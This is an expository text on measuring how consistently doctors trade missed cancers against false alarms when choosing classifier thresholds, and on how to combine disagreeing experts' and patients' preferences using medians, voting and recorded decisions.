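A doctor can be consistent in four ways. She gives the same answer when she sees the same pair of classifiers again. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she doesn't prefer C to A. She never picks a classifier that is worse than the other on both kinds of error. And she makes the same trade-off when the same figures appear in another form. Researchers have mostly studied such consistency on other tasks, such as deciding which of two patients should get a kidney, so the numbers below are only a rough guide to how consistent doctors would be when comparing classifiers.

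### Repeating a pair

To test whether the doctor repeats her answers, the builder shows her some pairs a second time with the left and right classifiers swapped. The retest agreement is the share of these pairs for which she picks the same classifier both times. Without the swap, a doctor who always picks the classifier on the left would look perfectly consistent. The repeated pairs should be close to her estimated cost ratio, where the choice is hard for her, because almost everyone answers an easy question the same way twice. A gap of several days makes it less likely that she remembers her first answers. The agreement scores of Ali and colleagues' ten participants don't measure retest agreement, because they come from new pairs.

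In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues describe a large repetition experiment. In the bigger of their two studies, online participants saw 60 pairs of fictional kidney patients per session. The patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and weight. Every session showed six of the pairs twice, including three that almost everyone agreed about and three that divided the participants.

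For each person and pair, the researchers measured stability as the share of showings on which the person made their more frequent choice. It averaged about 99% on the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on the divisive ones. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

These figures probably overstate how consistent the participants were. Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would score about 59%, not 50%, because the measure counts whichever side came up more often. The researchers also excluded any of the 82 recruits who gave fewer than 300 answers, and every session in which someone failed an attention check.

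Accidental clicks don't explain the changes, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to correct fewer than 2% of them. They took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds over the rest. They were less consistent when a model of their priorities gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that they mostly changed their minds about close calls. Going back and forth between the options may be another sign of a close call. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), people who moved back and forth between two chatbot responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with other people about which was better. A session can record both response times and movement between options without extra work for the doctor.

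Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. Part of the 20% disagreement comes from the fitting, since models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89%. The 80% and 73% figures are also not quite comparable, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise. Even so, people's priorities seem to have drifted between sessions. A builder can check for this by running the whole search again on another day and comparing the two cost ratios.

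The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and they chose between patients described by five facts. A doctor comparing two classifiers has fewer quantities to consider, but error counts are harder to interpret than a patient's age or weight, so it is unclear whether she would be more or less consistent than the participants.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports lower agreement when people compared the output of AI systems. Ten people chose between two chatbot answers to their own questions, then chose again three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 74% where they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few cases this gap could be due to chance. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to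 the other answer. The researchers then used only the clear preferences to test their model. A builder looking for a cost ratio can't leave out the close calls, because they are needed to locate the ratio.

Measured consistency also depends on how agreement is defined. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reversed order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but two ratings picked at random would be that close 52% of the time.

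### How errors add up over a search

Suppose a doctor answers each question wrongly with probability p, independently of her other answers. Her two answers to the same pair differ if exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability

2p(1 − p).

If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a search of 15 questions is free of errors with probability (1 − p)¹⁵. If the builder asks every question three times and takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

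| Chance that an answer is wrong | Repeated answers that differ | Searches without an error, 15 questions | Searches without an error, majority of three, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 46% | 90% |
| 12% | 21% | 15% | 54% |
| 20% | 32% | 4% | 19% |

The middle row is close to how consistently people answered the divisive kidney pairs, and the last row matches the 68% agreement in the chatbot study. Even though a doctor in the middle row gives the same answer to a repeated comparison 79% of the time, only about one in seven searches is free of errors.

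The builder will also know p only roughly. If a doctor repeats 8 of 10 answers, the 95% confidence interval for her true retest agreement runs from 44% to 97%. Ten repeats can expose a doctor who guesses on every pair, but they can't show which row of this table applies to her.

The table exaggerates the damage if errors occur mainly on close pairs. For example, suppose a doctor's cost ratio is 4 and the search asks one question per round, each time testing the middle of the remaining range for a0. After five correct answers, the estimate is 3.9. The last question tests whether her ratio is above or below 3.6, and a wrong answer changes the estimate to 3.3. The first question tests whether it is above or below 1. Getting that one wrong leads to an estimate of 0.9 even if all her other answers are right, but a doctor whose ratio is 4 will rarely do so.

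Suppose ten of the 15 questions are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and five are close, with an error rate of 14%. The search has no errors at all 43% of the time, but it has none on the easy questions 90% of the time. In most sessions, any errors are therefore on close questions, where they make the ratio less precise but not badly wrong.

Mistakes that recur are more dangerous, because low retest agreement shows that answers are unreliable but high agreement doesn't show that they are right. If the doctor wrongly believes that every false alarm at her hospital leads to surgery rather than a second scan, she will give false alarms too much weight on every pair. She will do the same next week, so her retest agreement may be 100%, and a majority of three answers will confirm the wrong ratio. The formula can't reveal the mistake either, since it gives 21% for both p = 0.88 and p = 0.12.

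Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the same problem with people who rate chatbot responses. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent, but will be answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. Errors also don't necessarily cancel out across raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some of that change may come from losing those raters' real opinions, but it is too large to treat inconsistency as noise that averages out.

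The builder can catch some recurring mistakes by asking the doctor, before the search, what she thinks happens to a patient after a false alarm and after a miss.

### Misjudging a pair or changing the trade-off

A doctor may have a fixed cost ratio but misjudge close pairs, or the ratio may change from one question to the next. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, call the first response noise and the second preference noise. They simulated people with both kinds and compared random questions with adaptive ones, which a program chooses based on earlier answers. The better of two adaptive methods beat random questions despite response noise, but with preference noise it did so only when the noise was small.

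The two kinds of noise need different remedies, and the builder may be able to tell them apart by enlarging the differences between the classifiers. Suppose the doctor keeps changing her answer when one classifier finds three more cancers and raises 18 more false alarms. The builder can multiply both differences by five, to 15 cancers and 90 false alarms. The classifiers still tie at a ratio of 6, but at any other ratio the gap between their scores is five times as large. If she misjudges small differences, she should now answer more consistently. If her ratio moves between 4 and 8, she will change her answer as often as before, and the builder should report that range instead of a single figure.

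Her ratio may also be unstable at first and settle during the session. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which people's first choices on an unfamiliar subject were unstable because they were still working out what they wanted. In their simulations, the better adaptive method usually recovered from a change in preferences when each option had five features. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, adaptive questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, because the program kept relying on answers given before the change.

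A linear score for two kinds of error has only one unknown weight, so a program that can revise its estimate should recover fairly easily when an expert's standard shifts after the first few answers. But a binary search doesn't return to ratios it has ruled out. If a doctor answers the first two questions with a ratio of 2 in mind and then settles on 9, those two answers have already ruled out every ratio above 3. The builder should therefore start with a few practice pairs that don't count, and repeat the search's opening questions at the end.

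Real people do change their minds in this way. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 laypeople about kidney allocation, using two of the pairs that had produced unstable answers in the repetition experiment. While explaining their reasons, four people changed their opinion about which facts mattered. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six lacked confidence in their decisions, and some wanted more information. A person who makes different assumptions about the missing information on different days will give different answers, even if their values haven't changed. When experts compare classifiers, the missing fact might be the stage of the cancers, which the builder can supply.

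### Letting the doctor decline to choose

Most sessions force the doctor to pick a classifier. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people don't have to choose. They showed two groups 15 pairs of kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient from each pair, while the 62 in the other could also flip a coin, which they did in 30% of their answers.

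When people who were allowed to flip a coin chose a patient instead, they picked the more popular one in the pair 89% of the time. People who had to choose did so 83% of the time. That share would have been about 77% if everyone who wanted to flip a coin had picked at random. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have preferred the coin picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. Their answers therefore still contain information, though less than the answers of people who were willing to choose.

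Forced choices can also be consistent but misleading. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less. But most preferred to flip a coin when they could. They noticed the difference but didn't think it should decide who got the kidney.

People may decline to choose because the options seem equally good, because both are unacceptable or both attractive, or because each is better in a different way. McElfresh and colleagues compared models of these reasons in a second study, with 40 pairs per person. Of the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once instead of choosing, 29 were best fitted by a model in which people flip when the options are nearly equal, and 22 by one in which they flip when both options are attractive. Another 30 were best fitted by a neural network, which doesn't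 explain why people flip.

A session could let a doctor answer "no clear preference" and then ask her why. If she finds the classifiers about equally good, her cost ratio is probably near the point where they tie, which is the point the search is meant to find. If she would refuse to use either, the builder can't infer anything about the ratio from her answer and needs better classifiers.

### Looking for cycles

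If a doctor prefers classifier B to A, C to B, and A to C, no performance metric can describe her choices, because any metric that scores B above A and C above B must also score C above A.

The search rarely tests for cycles because it compares neighbouring thresholds. To test for one, the builder takes two answers that form a chain, such as C over B and B over A, and later asks the expert to compare C and A. If she had preferred B to both A and C, no answer about A and C could create a cycle, so the question wouldn't test her consistency.

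A single cycle is weak evidence that the doctor is following a rule that doesn't fit any score, because careless answers can also produce one. If each of the three answers is wrong independently with probability p, the chance of a cycle is p(1 − p), half the chance that the doctor answers a repeated question differently. That is 11% at p = 0.12 and 25% for someone who guesses (p = 0.5). The builder should repeat all three questions. If the cycle comes back, the doctor is probably following such a rule.

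Suppose a doctor follows such a rule. She picks the classifier that misses fewer cancers, unless the difference is three or fewer. She considers a difference that small unimportant, so she then picks the one with fewer false alarms.

| Classifier | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 300 |
| B | 12 | 200 |
| C | 14 | 100 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because each step brings 100 fewer false alarms and only two more missed cancers, which are too few to matter to her. But she prefers A to C, because A misses four fewer cancers. Under a linear score, her first two choices imply a cost ratio below 50, and her last implies one above 50.

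Keswani and colleagues didn't look for cycles in their interviews, but seven of their 20 participants ignored small differences in facts they otherwise considered relevant. One put years of life first and looked at the number of dependents only when the years were close. Ignoring small differences can be a sensible way to simplify a hard decision about two patients, but in a search that offers only close pairs, it can hide a strong concern about missed cancers. The builder can show the doctor her three choices together and ask whether four extra misses in two steps are more acceptable than four at once.

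### Offering a dominated classifier

A classifier is dominated if it is worse than the other on both kinds of error. Choosing a dominated classifier conflicts with every metric that rewards fewer errors, including the non-linear metrics that Kitch and Shah allow.

If a doctor picks the worse classifier, she has probably misread the display or stopped paying attention. She may also have had another reason for her choice, such as a persuasive explanation of a prediction. Asking her "How many cancers does this one miss?" can show whether she misread the display or chose deliberately.

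The easy kidney pairs suggest that attentive people rarely fail such a check. In two of the three pairs, one patient was at least as good as the other on every fact, assuming that more years gained, more dependents, a longer wait, longer working hours and a healthier weight count in a patient's favour. Participants chose that patient in 99.7% and 99.5% of showings. People who are new to confusion matrices will probably do worse, since the researchers had already removed sessions with failed attention checks.

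A doctor can pass the check and still misread the display. Suppose she mistakes false alarms for misses and misses for false alarms. In a dominated pair, the better classifier has the lower number in both columns, so she still picks the right one. On every other pair, she weighs the errors the wrong way round. The only way to catch this mistake is to ask her directly about the numbers.

The builder can also include a pair of identical classifiers. A doctor who reports a strong preference between them isn't comparing the figures.

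### Changing the display

In the last of the four tests, the builder shows some pairs again with the same information presented differently. For example, "finds 90 of 100 cancers" becomes "misses 10 of 100", or the false alarms move from the right-hand column to the left. The change must not remove information, such as the number of healthy patients.

Wording can change people's choices. In the standard example from Tversky and Kahneman, which Ghafouri and colleagues cite, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate.

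The direction of the changes distinguishes an effect of the display from carelessness. If careless errors are equally likely to go either way, the chance that six changed answers all move towards the classifier with fewer misses is 1 in 64. So if all six move that way under the new wording, the wording is probably responsible. The cost ratio then depends partly on the designer's choice of words, and asking more questions in the same words won't correct that. The builder can show the doctor both versions side by side and let her reconsider, or report the ratio from each version.

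Good retest agreement under one display doesn't rule out different judgements under another. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people's preferences between the same responses presented as text and as audio. The ratings were about equally reliable in both forms, but people who listened used narrower decision thresholds and paid less attention to a response's length. The experiment shows that two displays can be equally reliable and still give different results, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because reading and listening differ far more than two tables of error counts do.

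### Seeing one classifier at a time

Showing two classifiers side by side also affects the expert's answer. In the 1990s, the psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that people can reverse a preference when they judge options one at a time. In his best-known example, one second-hand music dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, and the other has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among people who saw only one, those who saw the intact dictionary offered more.

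Hsee's explanation was that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Anybody can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. A doctor may likewise have no idea whether 1,485 false alarms among 10,000 women is a normal number, even though she can easily see that 25 missed cancers are bad. She might therefore go mostly by the misses if she saw each classifier alone, but give false alarms much more weight if she saw 1,485 next to 495.

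An expert may prefer one classifier when she compares two side by side but rate the other higher when she sees each alone. To check for this, the builder can have her rate each classifier by itself on different days and see whether the ratings put them in the same order as her choices. If they don't, it isn't obvious which judgement the builder should use. The comparison helps her notice differences she would otherwise overlook, but after the hospital installs a classifier, she will work with only that one, and her satisfaction will depend on how she judges it by itself.

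*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) offers some evidence in favour of comparisons. Annotators judged the same kind of aesthetic material either in pairs or one item at a time. Their rankings correlated more strongly with the group's consensus when they compared pairs (0.78 to 0.92) than when they scored single items (0.71 to 0.87). They also used the scoring scale very differently. One annotator gave the highest or lowest score to 10% of the items and another to 81%, which supports the earlier argument that people have no common scale for marks. The paper doesn't show that comparisons predict what someone will be happy to use, and its correlations measure how well people agree with each other, not how consistent each person is.

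### Preferences that form during the questions

All of these checks assume that the doctor already has a trade-off before the session starts. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found reason to doubt this in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If people had a fixed value for each bet, they should have put the higher price on the bet they chose.

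Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. On this view, a doctor who has never compared misses with false alarms has no cost ratio before the session. She will construct a higher one if the display draws attention to missed cancers than if the instructions describe unnecessary biopsies.

Even a new preference can be worth knowing. Ghafouri and colleagues criticise how AI companies use such judgements, but accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that one can measure and use. They object when choices vary with features that shouldn't matter, such as wording or order, or when the person has no opinion at all. Keswani and colleagues add that deliberation may be desirable if it leads people to preferences that represent them better. A doctor who has thought through the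 consequences of both errors for the first time may hold a better-considered view than she did before.

An experiment could help decide between these views. A researcher would randomly assign each doctor to start with pairs that tie at a low cost ratio, such as 2, or at a high one, such as 50. Two weeks later, each doctor would repeat the search with a different display, starting with the other kind of pair.

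| When the doctor forms her trade-off | First session | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | Both groups have similar ratios | Each doctor's ratio stays about the same |
| During the first session, and she keeps it | The groups' ratios differ | Each doctor's ratio stays about the same |
| Afresh in every session | The groups' ratios differ | Each doctor's ratio changes with the new opening pairs or display |

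The middle row is the hardest to interpret. Each doctor would pass a retest, but different opening questions would have given her a different, equally stable ratio. You can't distinguish this case from the one in the row above by giving one doctor an ordinary retest, so the experiment needs two groups.

Whether such a ratio is good enough depends on the alternative. A hospital has to set some threshold, and a builder who maximises accuracy has chosen a cost ratio of 1 without asking anybody. If both groups of doctors end up between 6 and 12, the opening questions have influenced them, but all their ratios still reflect the view that a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If one group ends up at 3 and the other at 40, the ratios mostly reflect the opening questions, and the builder shouldn't use either one to set a threshold.

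## Deciding what to do when experts disagree

Two doctors can each be consistent and still have different cost ratios. If a hospital uses the same classifier for all its patients, it needs one threshold, so somebody has to combine the doctors' answers or choose between them.

### How far patients and professionals differ

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, measured such a disagreement with a discrete choice experiment. The experiment was about CT colonography, a scan for bowel cancer and polyps (growths that can turn into cancer). People with a positive scan then have a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel from inside with a camera.

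The researchers had 75 patients and 50 health professionals choose between a standard scan and an enhanced one. In the cancer questions, the standard scan found 85% of cancers (its sensitivity) and cleared 95% of healthy people (its specificity). The enhanced scan always had 95% sensitivity, but its specificity ranged from 95% down to 10% across questions. Ten of every 5,000 people screened have cancer, so in a group that size the enhanced scan finds one more cancer, and each five-point fall in specificity adds about 250 false alarms. The table shows the largest fall in specificity that the median participant accepted in return for ten more points of sensitivity.

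| | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer: accepted fall in specificity | 85 points | 25 points |
| Cancer: extra false alarms per extra cancer found | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Polyps: accepted fall in specificity | 55 points | 15 points |
| Polyps: extra false alarms per extra person found | 16.5 | 4.5 |

Boone and colleagues give ratios of 22 and 6 in the last row because they apply the fall in specificity to all 5,000 people. A quarter of those people have polyps and can't receive a false alarm, and excluding them lowers the ratios to 16.5 and 4.5. The correction is negligible for cancer.

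The patients' median for cancer is at the top of the scale. Of the 72 patients in the analysis, 27 accepted the enhanced scan however many false alarms it raised, compared with 3 of the 50 professionals. The gap may partly reflect age, since all the patients were at least 55 and all but one of the professionals were younger. The professionals also knew more about the tests.

These ratios are hard to take literally. Boone and colleagues told participants that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At the patients' median ratio, eight or nine people would suffer a perforation for each additional cancer found. Someone with a ratio of 4,250 should also prefer to send everyone straight to colonoscopy without a scan. Compared with the standard scan, that would avoid 1.5 missed cancers per 5,000 people but add 4,740 unnecessary colonoscopies, or 3,160 for each missed cancer avoided. Some patients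 may want this, but the study didn't offer it as an option.

Participants may have weighed percentage points rather than numbers of people. The median professional gave up 2.5 points of specificity for each point of sensitivity, and the median patient gave up 8.5. In Ali and colleagues' study, 35% of patients had cancer, so the median ratio of about 6.5 false alarms per miss corresponds to 3.5 points of specificity for each point of sensitivity. The two studies' ratios are therefore similar in points, although they differ by a factor of several hundred in people. One could test this explanation by asking the same professionals about a group in which 2% have cancer instead of 0.2%. If they still stop at 25 points of specificity, the ratio will be about 120 false alarms per miss, and the earlier 1,250 was mostly due to the rarity of the disease.

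### Preferences about AI diagnosis

Professionals don't always put missed cases first. In the eye screening survey by Lin and colleagues, an overdiagnosis rate of 10% lowered medical staff's odds of choosing an option by 39% compared with no overdiagnosis. Missed diagnosis rates between 0% and 20% had no significant effect on their choices. Neither error significantly affected the choices of the 318 residents, who mainly wanted a doctor to be involved. Full automation lowered their odds of choosing an option by 76% compared with diagnosis by doctors alone.

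Taken literally, the staff's answers imply that missed eye disease doesn't matter, which is not believable. Each option had seven features, including cost and waiting time, so they may have simplified the task by looking at only a few. The staff also ran screening programmes, so they may have been more familiar with needless referrals than with undetected disease.

An average can also hide disagreement between groups. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, surveyed 802 Australians eligible for breast screening. On average, they strongly opposed screening by AI alone. But a statistical model divided them into three groups, and the 40% who cared most about accuracy had no significant objection to AI screening alone. Another 42% were strongly against AI, and 18% were concerned about it. The survey described accuracy as the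 share of radiologists whom the AI outperformed, so it can't show how participants would trade misses against false alarms.

Few studies directly compare professionals with the public. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 choice-experiment studies, and only the one by Lin and colleagues ran separate experiments with the two groups. Future comparisons should make sure that both groups understand the accuracy figures. The US survey in *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* did this by teaching participants that the true positive rate is a share of people with the condition and the true negative rate is a share of people without it, then giving them quizzes with feedback.

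### Disagreeing about consequences

People who disagree about a classifier may want the same outcome but have different beliefs about what would produce it. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues interviewed eight social work students and four parents about an algorithm that helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. In video calls of about 90 minutes, participants compared pairs of invented cases, looked at the algorithm's results for different groups and explained their views.

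Cheng and colleagues also asked which conditions a fair algorithm should meet for five characteristics, such as the child's age and the family's race. Participants supported equal false positive and false negative rates in 67% of their answers, equal shares of high-risk predictions in 43%, and leaving the characteristic out of the algorithm in 42%. But many preferred unequal accuracy between groups to lower accuracy overall. Participants rarely agreed on whether two particular cases should get the same prediction.

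Six of the eight students and two of the four parents supported equal error rates. The researchers found no clear division between the two groups, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

The reasons are more informative than the percentages. One parent didn't want the algorithm to have a family's race as an input, because that would leave room for racism. One student wanted race included so that the algorithm could counteract racial bias. Both wanted less discrimination but disagreed about which algorithm would produce it. A builder can investigate that by training both versions and comparing their errors. Settling it by vote would mean treating the disagreement as a difference in values.

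Two doctors may also give different cost ratios because they disagree about what happens after a false alarm. If so, they should find out who is right before anyone averages their ratios.

### Averaging ten people's weights

Once the facts are settled, resolving the remaining differences requires a rule. The table shows four ways to combine the weights of Ali and colleagues' ten participants, whose cost ratios ranged from 1.8 to 31.

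| Rule | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight | 6.5 | 13.3% |
| Mean weight | 5.5 | 15.5% |
| Mean number of false alarms per miss | 10.5 | 8.7% |
| Mean number of misses per false alarm, inverted | 4.9 | 16.9% |

The last two rows average the same ten opinions, yet one result is more than twice the other. A person's choices reveal only the ratio between the two weights, so anyone who adds up several people's scores must first assume a way to scale them, and the participants' answers can't show which assumption is right. If a false alarm is equally bad for everyone, the two participants with a ratio of 31 give misses a very large weight, which raises the average to 10.5. If a miss is equally bad for everyone, those two give false alarms a very small weight, and the result is 4.9. The mean weight assumes that each person's two weights add up to the same total.

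The choice of rule has practical consequences. In the artificial population from the search example, lowering the threshold from 16.9% to 8.7% finds about nine more cancers per 1,000 people and raises about 66 more false alarms.

The mean can be much less precise than the median. Moving the two highest ratios from the bottom of their range, 20, to the top, 63, changes the mean from 8.3 to 16.9 but leaves the median at 6.5. The median can also be calculated when some people accept any number of false alarms, as long as they are a minority, so Boone and colleagues didn't have to invent a limit for the 30 participants who never named one.

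### Why majority voting settles on the median

Suppose the ten participants vote on pairs of thresholds, each choosing the one that scores higher on their own metric. As the threshold increases, each person's score rises until the threshold reaches their weight, then falls.

Any threshold above the median, 13.3%, is worse for everyone whose weight is at or below 13.3%, because raising the threshold moves it away from their peak. These people make up half of the group, so the higher threshold can't win a majority. The same reasoning applies to lower thresholds and the people whose weights are above 13.3%. In the artificial population, 13.3% beats both 5% and 25% by eight votes to two. Robertson and colleagues trace this argument to a 1948 article by the economist Duncan Black.

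A group can go through the search together and vote on each pair of classifiers. If everyone's score is linear, the majority chooses as a single person with the median weight would. With an even number of people, votes may tie, here between 12.5% and 14.1%.

Voting also gives people little reason to exaggerate. If the two participants with a ratio of 31 pretended that theirs was 99, the mean ratio would rise from 10.5 to 24, but the median wouldn't change.

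However, the median doesn't reflect how far away the other ratios are. Those two participants would have the same influence if their ratio were 8. The median can also be unstable in a divided group. Suppose five of 11 doctors want a threshold of 5% and six want 40%. The median is 40%, a cost ratio of 1.5, but if one doctor switches from 40% to 5%, the median becomes 5%, a ratio of 19. In such a group, the builder should report both positions and find out why the experts disagree.

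### Why this fails with several weights

When people weight several kinds of error, their favourite classifiers no longer lie along a single line, and a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In an invented example, three specialists are choosing a classifier to screen for three eye diseases. Each gives a weight of 0.8 to missed cases of the disease they treat and 0.1 to missed cases of each of the other two.

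| Classifier | Missed glaucoma | Missed diabetic eye disease | Missed macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Y | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Z | 20 | 30 | 10 |

The glaucoma specialist ranks the classifiers X, Z, Y. The diabetes specialist ranks them Y, X, Z, and the macular degeneration specialist ranks them Z, Y, X. By two votes to one, the group prefers X to Z, Z to Y and Y to X, so it has no favourite even though each specialist is consistent.

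Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the result. If the group first compares X with Y and then the winner with Z, it ends up with Z. If it starts with Y and Z, it ends up with X. Averaging the specialists' weights doesn't help either, because each disease then gets a weight of one third and each classifier misses 60 cases, so the three tie.

Metrics that include fairness, such as the one in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020), pose the same difficulty because they have several weights. It is safer to work out each person's weights separately and show the group which classifiers different combinations of weights would select. If the group insists on voting, it should fix the voting order in advance and check for cycles.

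### Asking a group as if it were one expert

Robertson and colleagues' method finds the median without first working out each person's weight. Experts decide whether to flag individual patients, and the program treats the group as one expert who draws a new threshold at random before every answer. Their earlier method, *Probabilistic Performance Metric Elicitation*, also covered groups. The later one works as follows:

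1. The program starts with a belief spread evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and finds the median of that belief.
2. It selects patients whose predicted probability is close to this median and asks members of the group whether to flag them.
3. It keeps asking until one side is clearly ahead. After m answers, the lead must be at least √(2m·(ln(m + 1) − ln γ)), which limits the chance of a wrong verdict to γ/2.
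4. If the majority would flag these patients, lower thresholds become more likely, and otherwise higher ones do. The program multiplies its belief on the favoured side by 2α and on the other side by 2(1 − α), where α is its confidence in the verdict. It then returns to the second step with the new median.

Anyone who implements this should check the direction of the update, because the printed algorithm has the two sides the wrong way round.

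The third step can take a lot of the experts' time. With γ = 0.1, the program needs ten answers if everyone agrees, about 33 if eight in ten would flag the patient, and more than 400 if six in ten would. Close votes are unavoidable because the program searches for the point where the group splits evenly. Collecting so many answers is worthwhile only if the people answering are a sample of a larger population. If ten doctors are the whole group and each answers reliably, one vote each is enough.

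The method can also find other thresholds, such as the one at which a quarter of the group would flag a patient, so a hospital can see how widely opinions differ. In a test on breast cancer data, the program learned from simulated doctors who each used a random 15 of the 30 features. After 15 cases, its threshold was off by 0.063 on average, compared with 0.176 for a method that couldn't choose its cases. Robertson and colleagues did not test the method on people.

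Treating a group as one uncertain expert hides whether its members disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent. If half the doctors at a hospital always use a threshold of 5% and half always use 40%, their pooled answers look like those of one doctor who switches between the two. The hospital should talk to the divided doctors about their reasons, but a doctor who keeps switching may need a clearer display. The program should therefore save who gave each answer.

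### Whose trade-off should count

Someone has to decide whom to ask before combining the answers. Boone and colleagues report a combined ratio of 2,250 for cancer, based on repeated samples with equal numbers of patients and professionals. This sampling gives the two groups equal influence, which is itself a decision about whose judgement counts. Using a standard measure doesn't avoid the question. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that the area under the ROC curve, a common summary of accuracy, sets a weighting automatically.

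The best argument for asking clinicians is that they have seen the consequences of both kinds of error. Knowing these consequences changes people's answers. Some participants in the study by Boone and colleagues accepted every offer, but about a third of them set a limit after being reminded of the harms of false alarms. However, clinicians also have their own interests. A doctor who expects more blame for a missed cancer than for an unnecessary colonoscopy may set the threshold to avoid missing cancers.

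Patients have a claim because they suffer the consequences. Before a screening test, any of them might turn out to have the missed cancer or the perforated bowel, so each has a reason to take both risks seriously. This argument is weaker when the two errors harm different people. Koyejo's course slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, contrast cancer diagnosis with predicting reoffending, where a false positive can unjustly keep a defendant in prison. If the algorithm misses a dangerous person, someone else may become the victim of a crime, so neither defendants nor potential victims could fairly set the ratio alone.

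The wider public pays for screening and includes future patients and people who wait longer for a colonoscopy because of other people's false alarms. A programme also depends on public support. Pearce and colleagues predict from survey answers that introducing AI against people's preferences could reduce participation in breast screening by up to 22%. Cheng and colleagues describe a tool for scheduling school start times in Boston that failed for lack of support, because its designers had overlooked the burden on families with children at different schools. The main objection to consulting the public is that people often know little about the subject. Only 21% of Pearce and colleagues' participants knew that two radiologists read each mammogram.

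The hospital or health service has to provide the follow-up tests and can see what else the same staff and money could do. At the professionals' median trade-off, finding one more cancer would take 1,250 additional colonoscopies, some of which might otherwise have gone to people with symptoms. However, an institution may give more weight to its own costs than to harm that patients suffer at home.

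For a medical screening test, informed patients seem to have the strongest claim to set the cost ratio, since they face the risks of both kinds of error. Clinicians can make sure patients have the facts right. The hospital should state how many follow-up tests it can provide as a separate limit, instead of lowering the ratio until the numbers fit. Then, if the limit forces a higher threshold, everyone can see that the reason is a staff shortage, and the hospital can lower the threshold when it hires more people. When the two kinds of error harm different people, representatives of both groups should take part, and a public body should make the final decision.

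### What to record

People can contest a weight only if they can find out where it came from. Published studies often leave out part of this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that only 14 of their 27 studies reported how they had randomised their questions. The person running the session should save the following:

- **The participants.** Record how they were recruited, which group each belongs to and who declined to take part.
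- **The questions.** Keep every pair as it appeared on the screen, the order of the pairs, the share of patients with the disease and the description of what happens after each error.
- **The individual answers.** Save each person's choices, weight and range of plausible weights, along with the reasons they gave. Include people who accepted any number of false alarms, and state what value the calculation gave them.
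- **The rule for combining answers.** Choose it before seeing the results, and report what the other rules would have given.
- **The decision.** Name the people who made it, the threshold they set, the version of the model and the patients it applies to. Note any limit on staff or money that changed the threshold.
- **The review.** Set a date for reconsidering the weight, and list events that should bring it forward, such as a safer follow-up test.

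With such a record, a patients' group could recalculate Boone and colleagues' combined ratio using only the patients' answers and show that it rises from 2,250 to 4,250. The hospital could reply that more than a third of those patients never named a limit, and the two sides could then ask the patients who didn't name one why.
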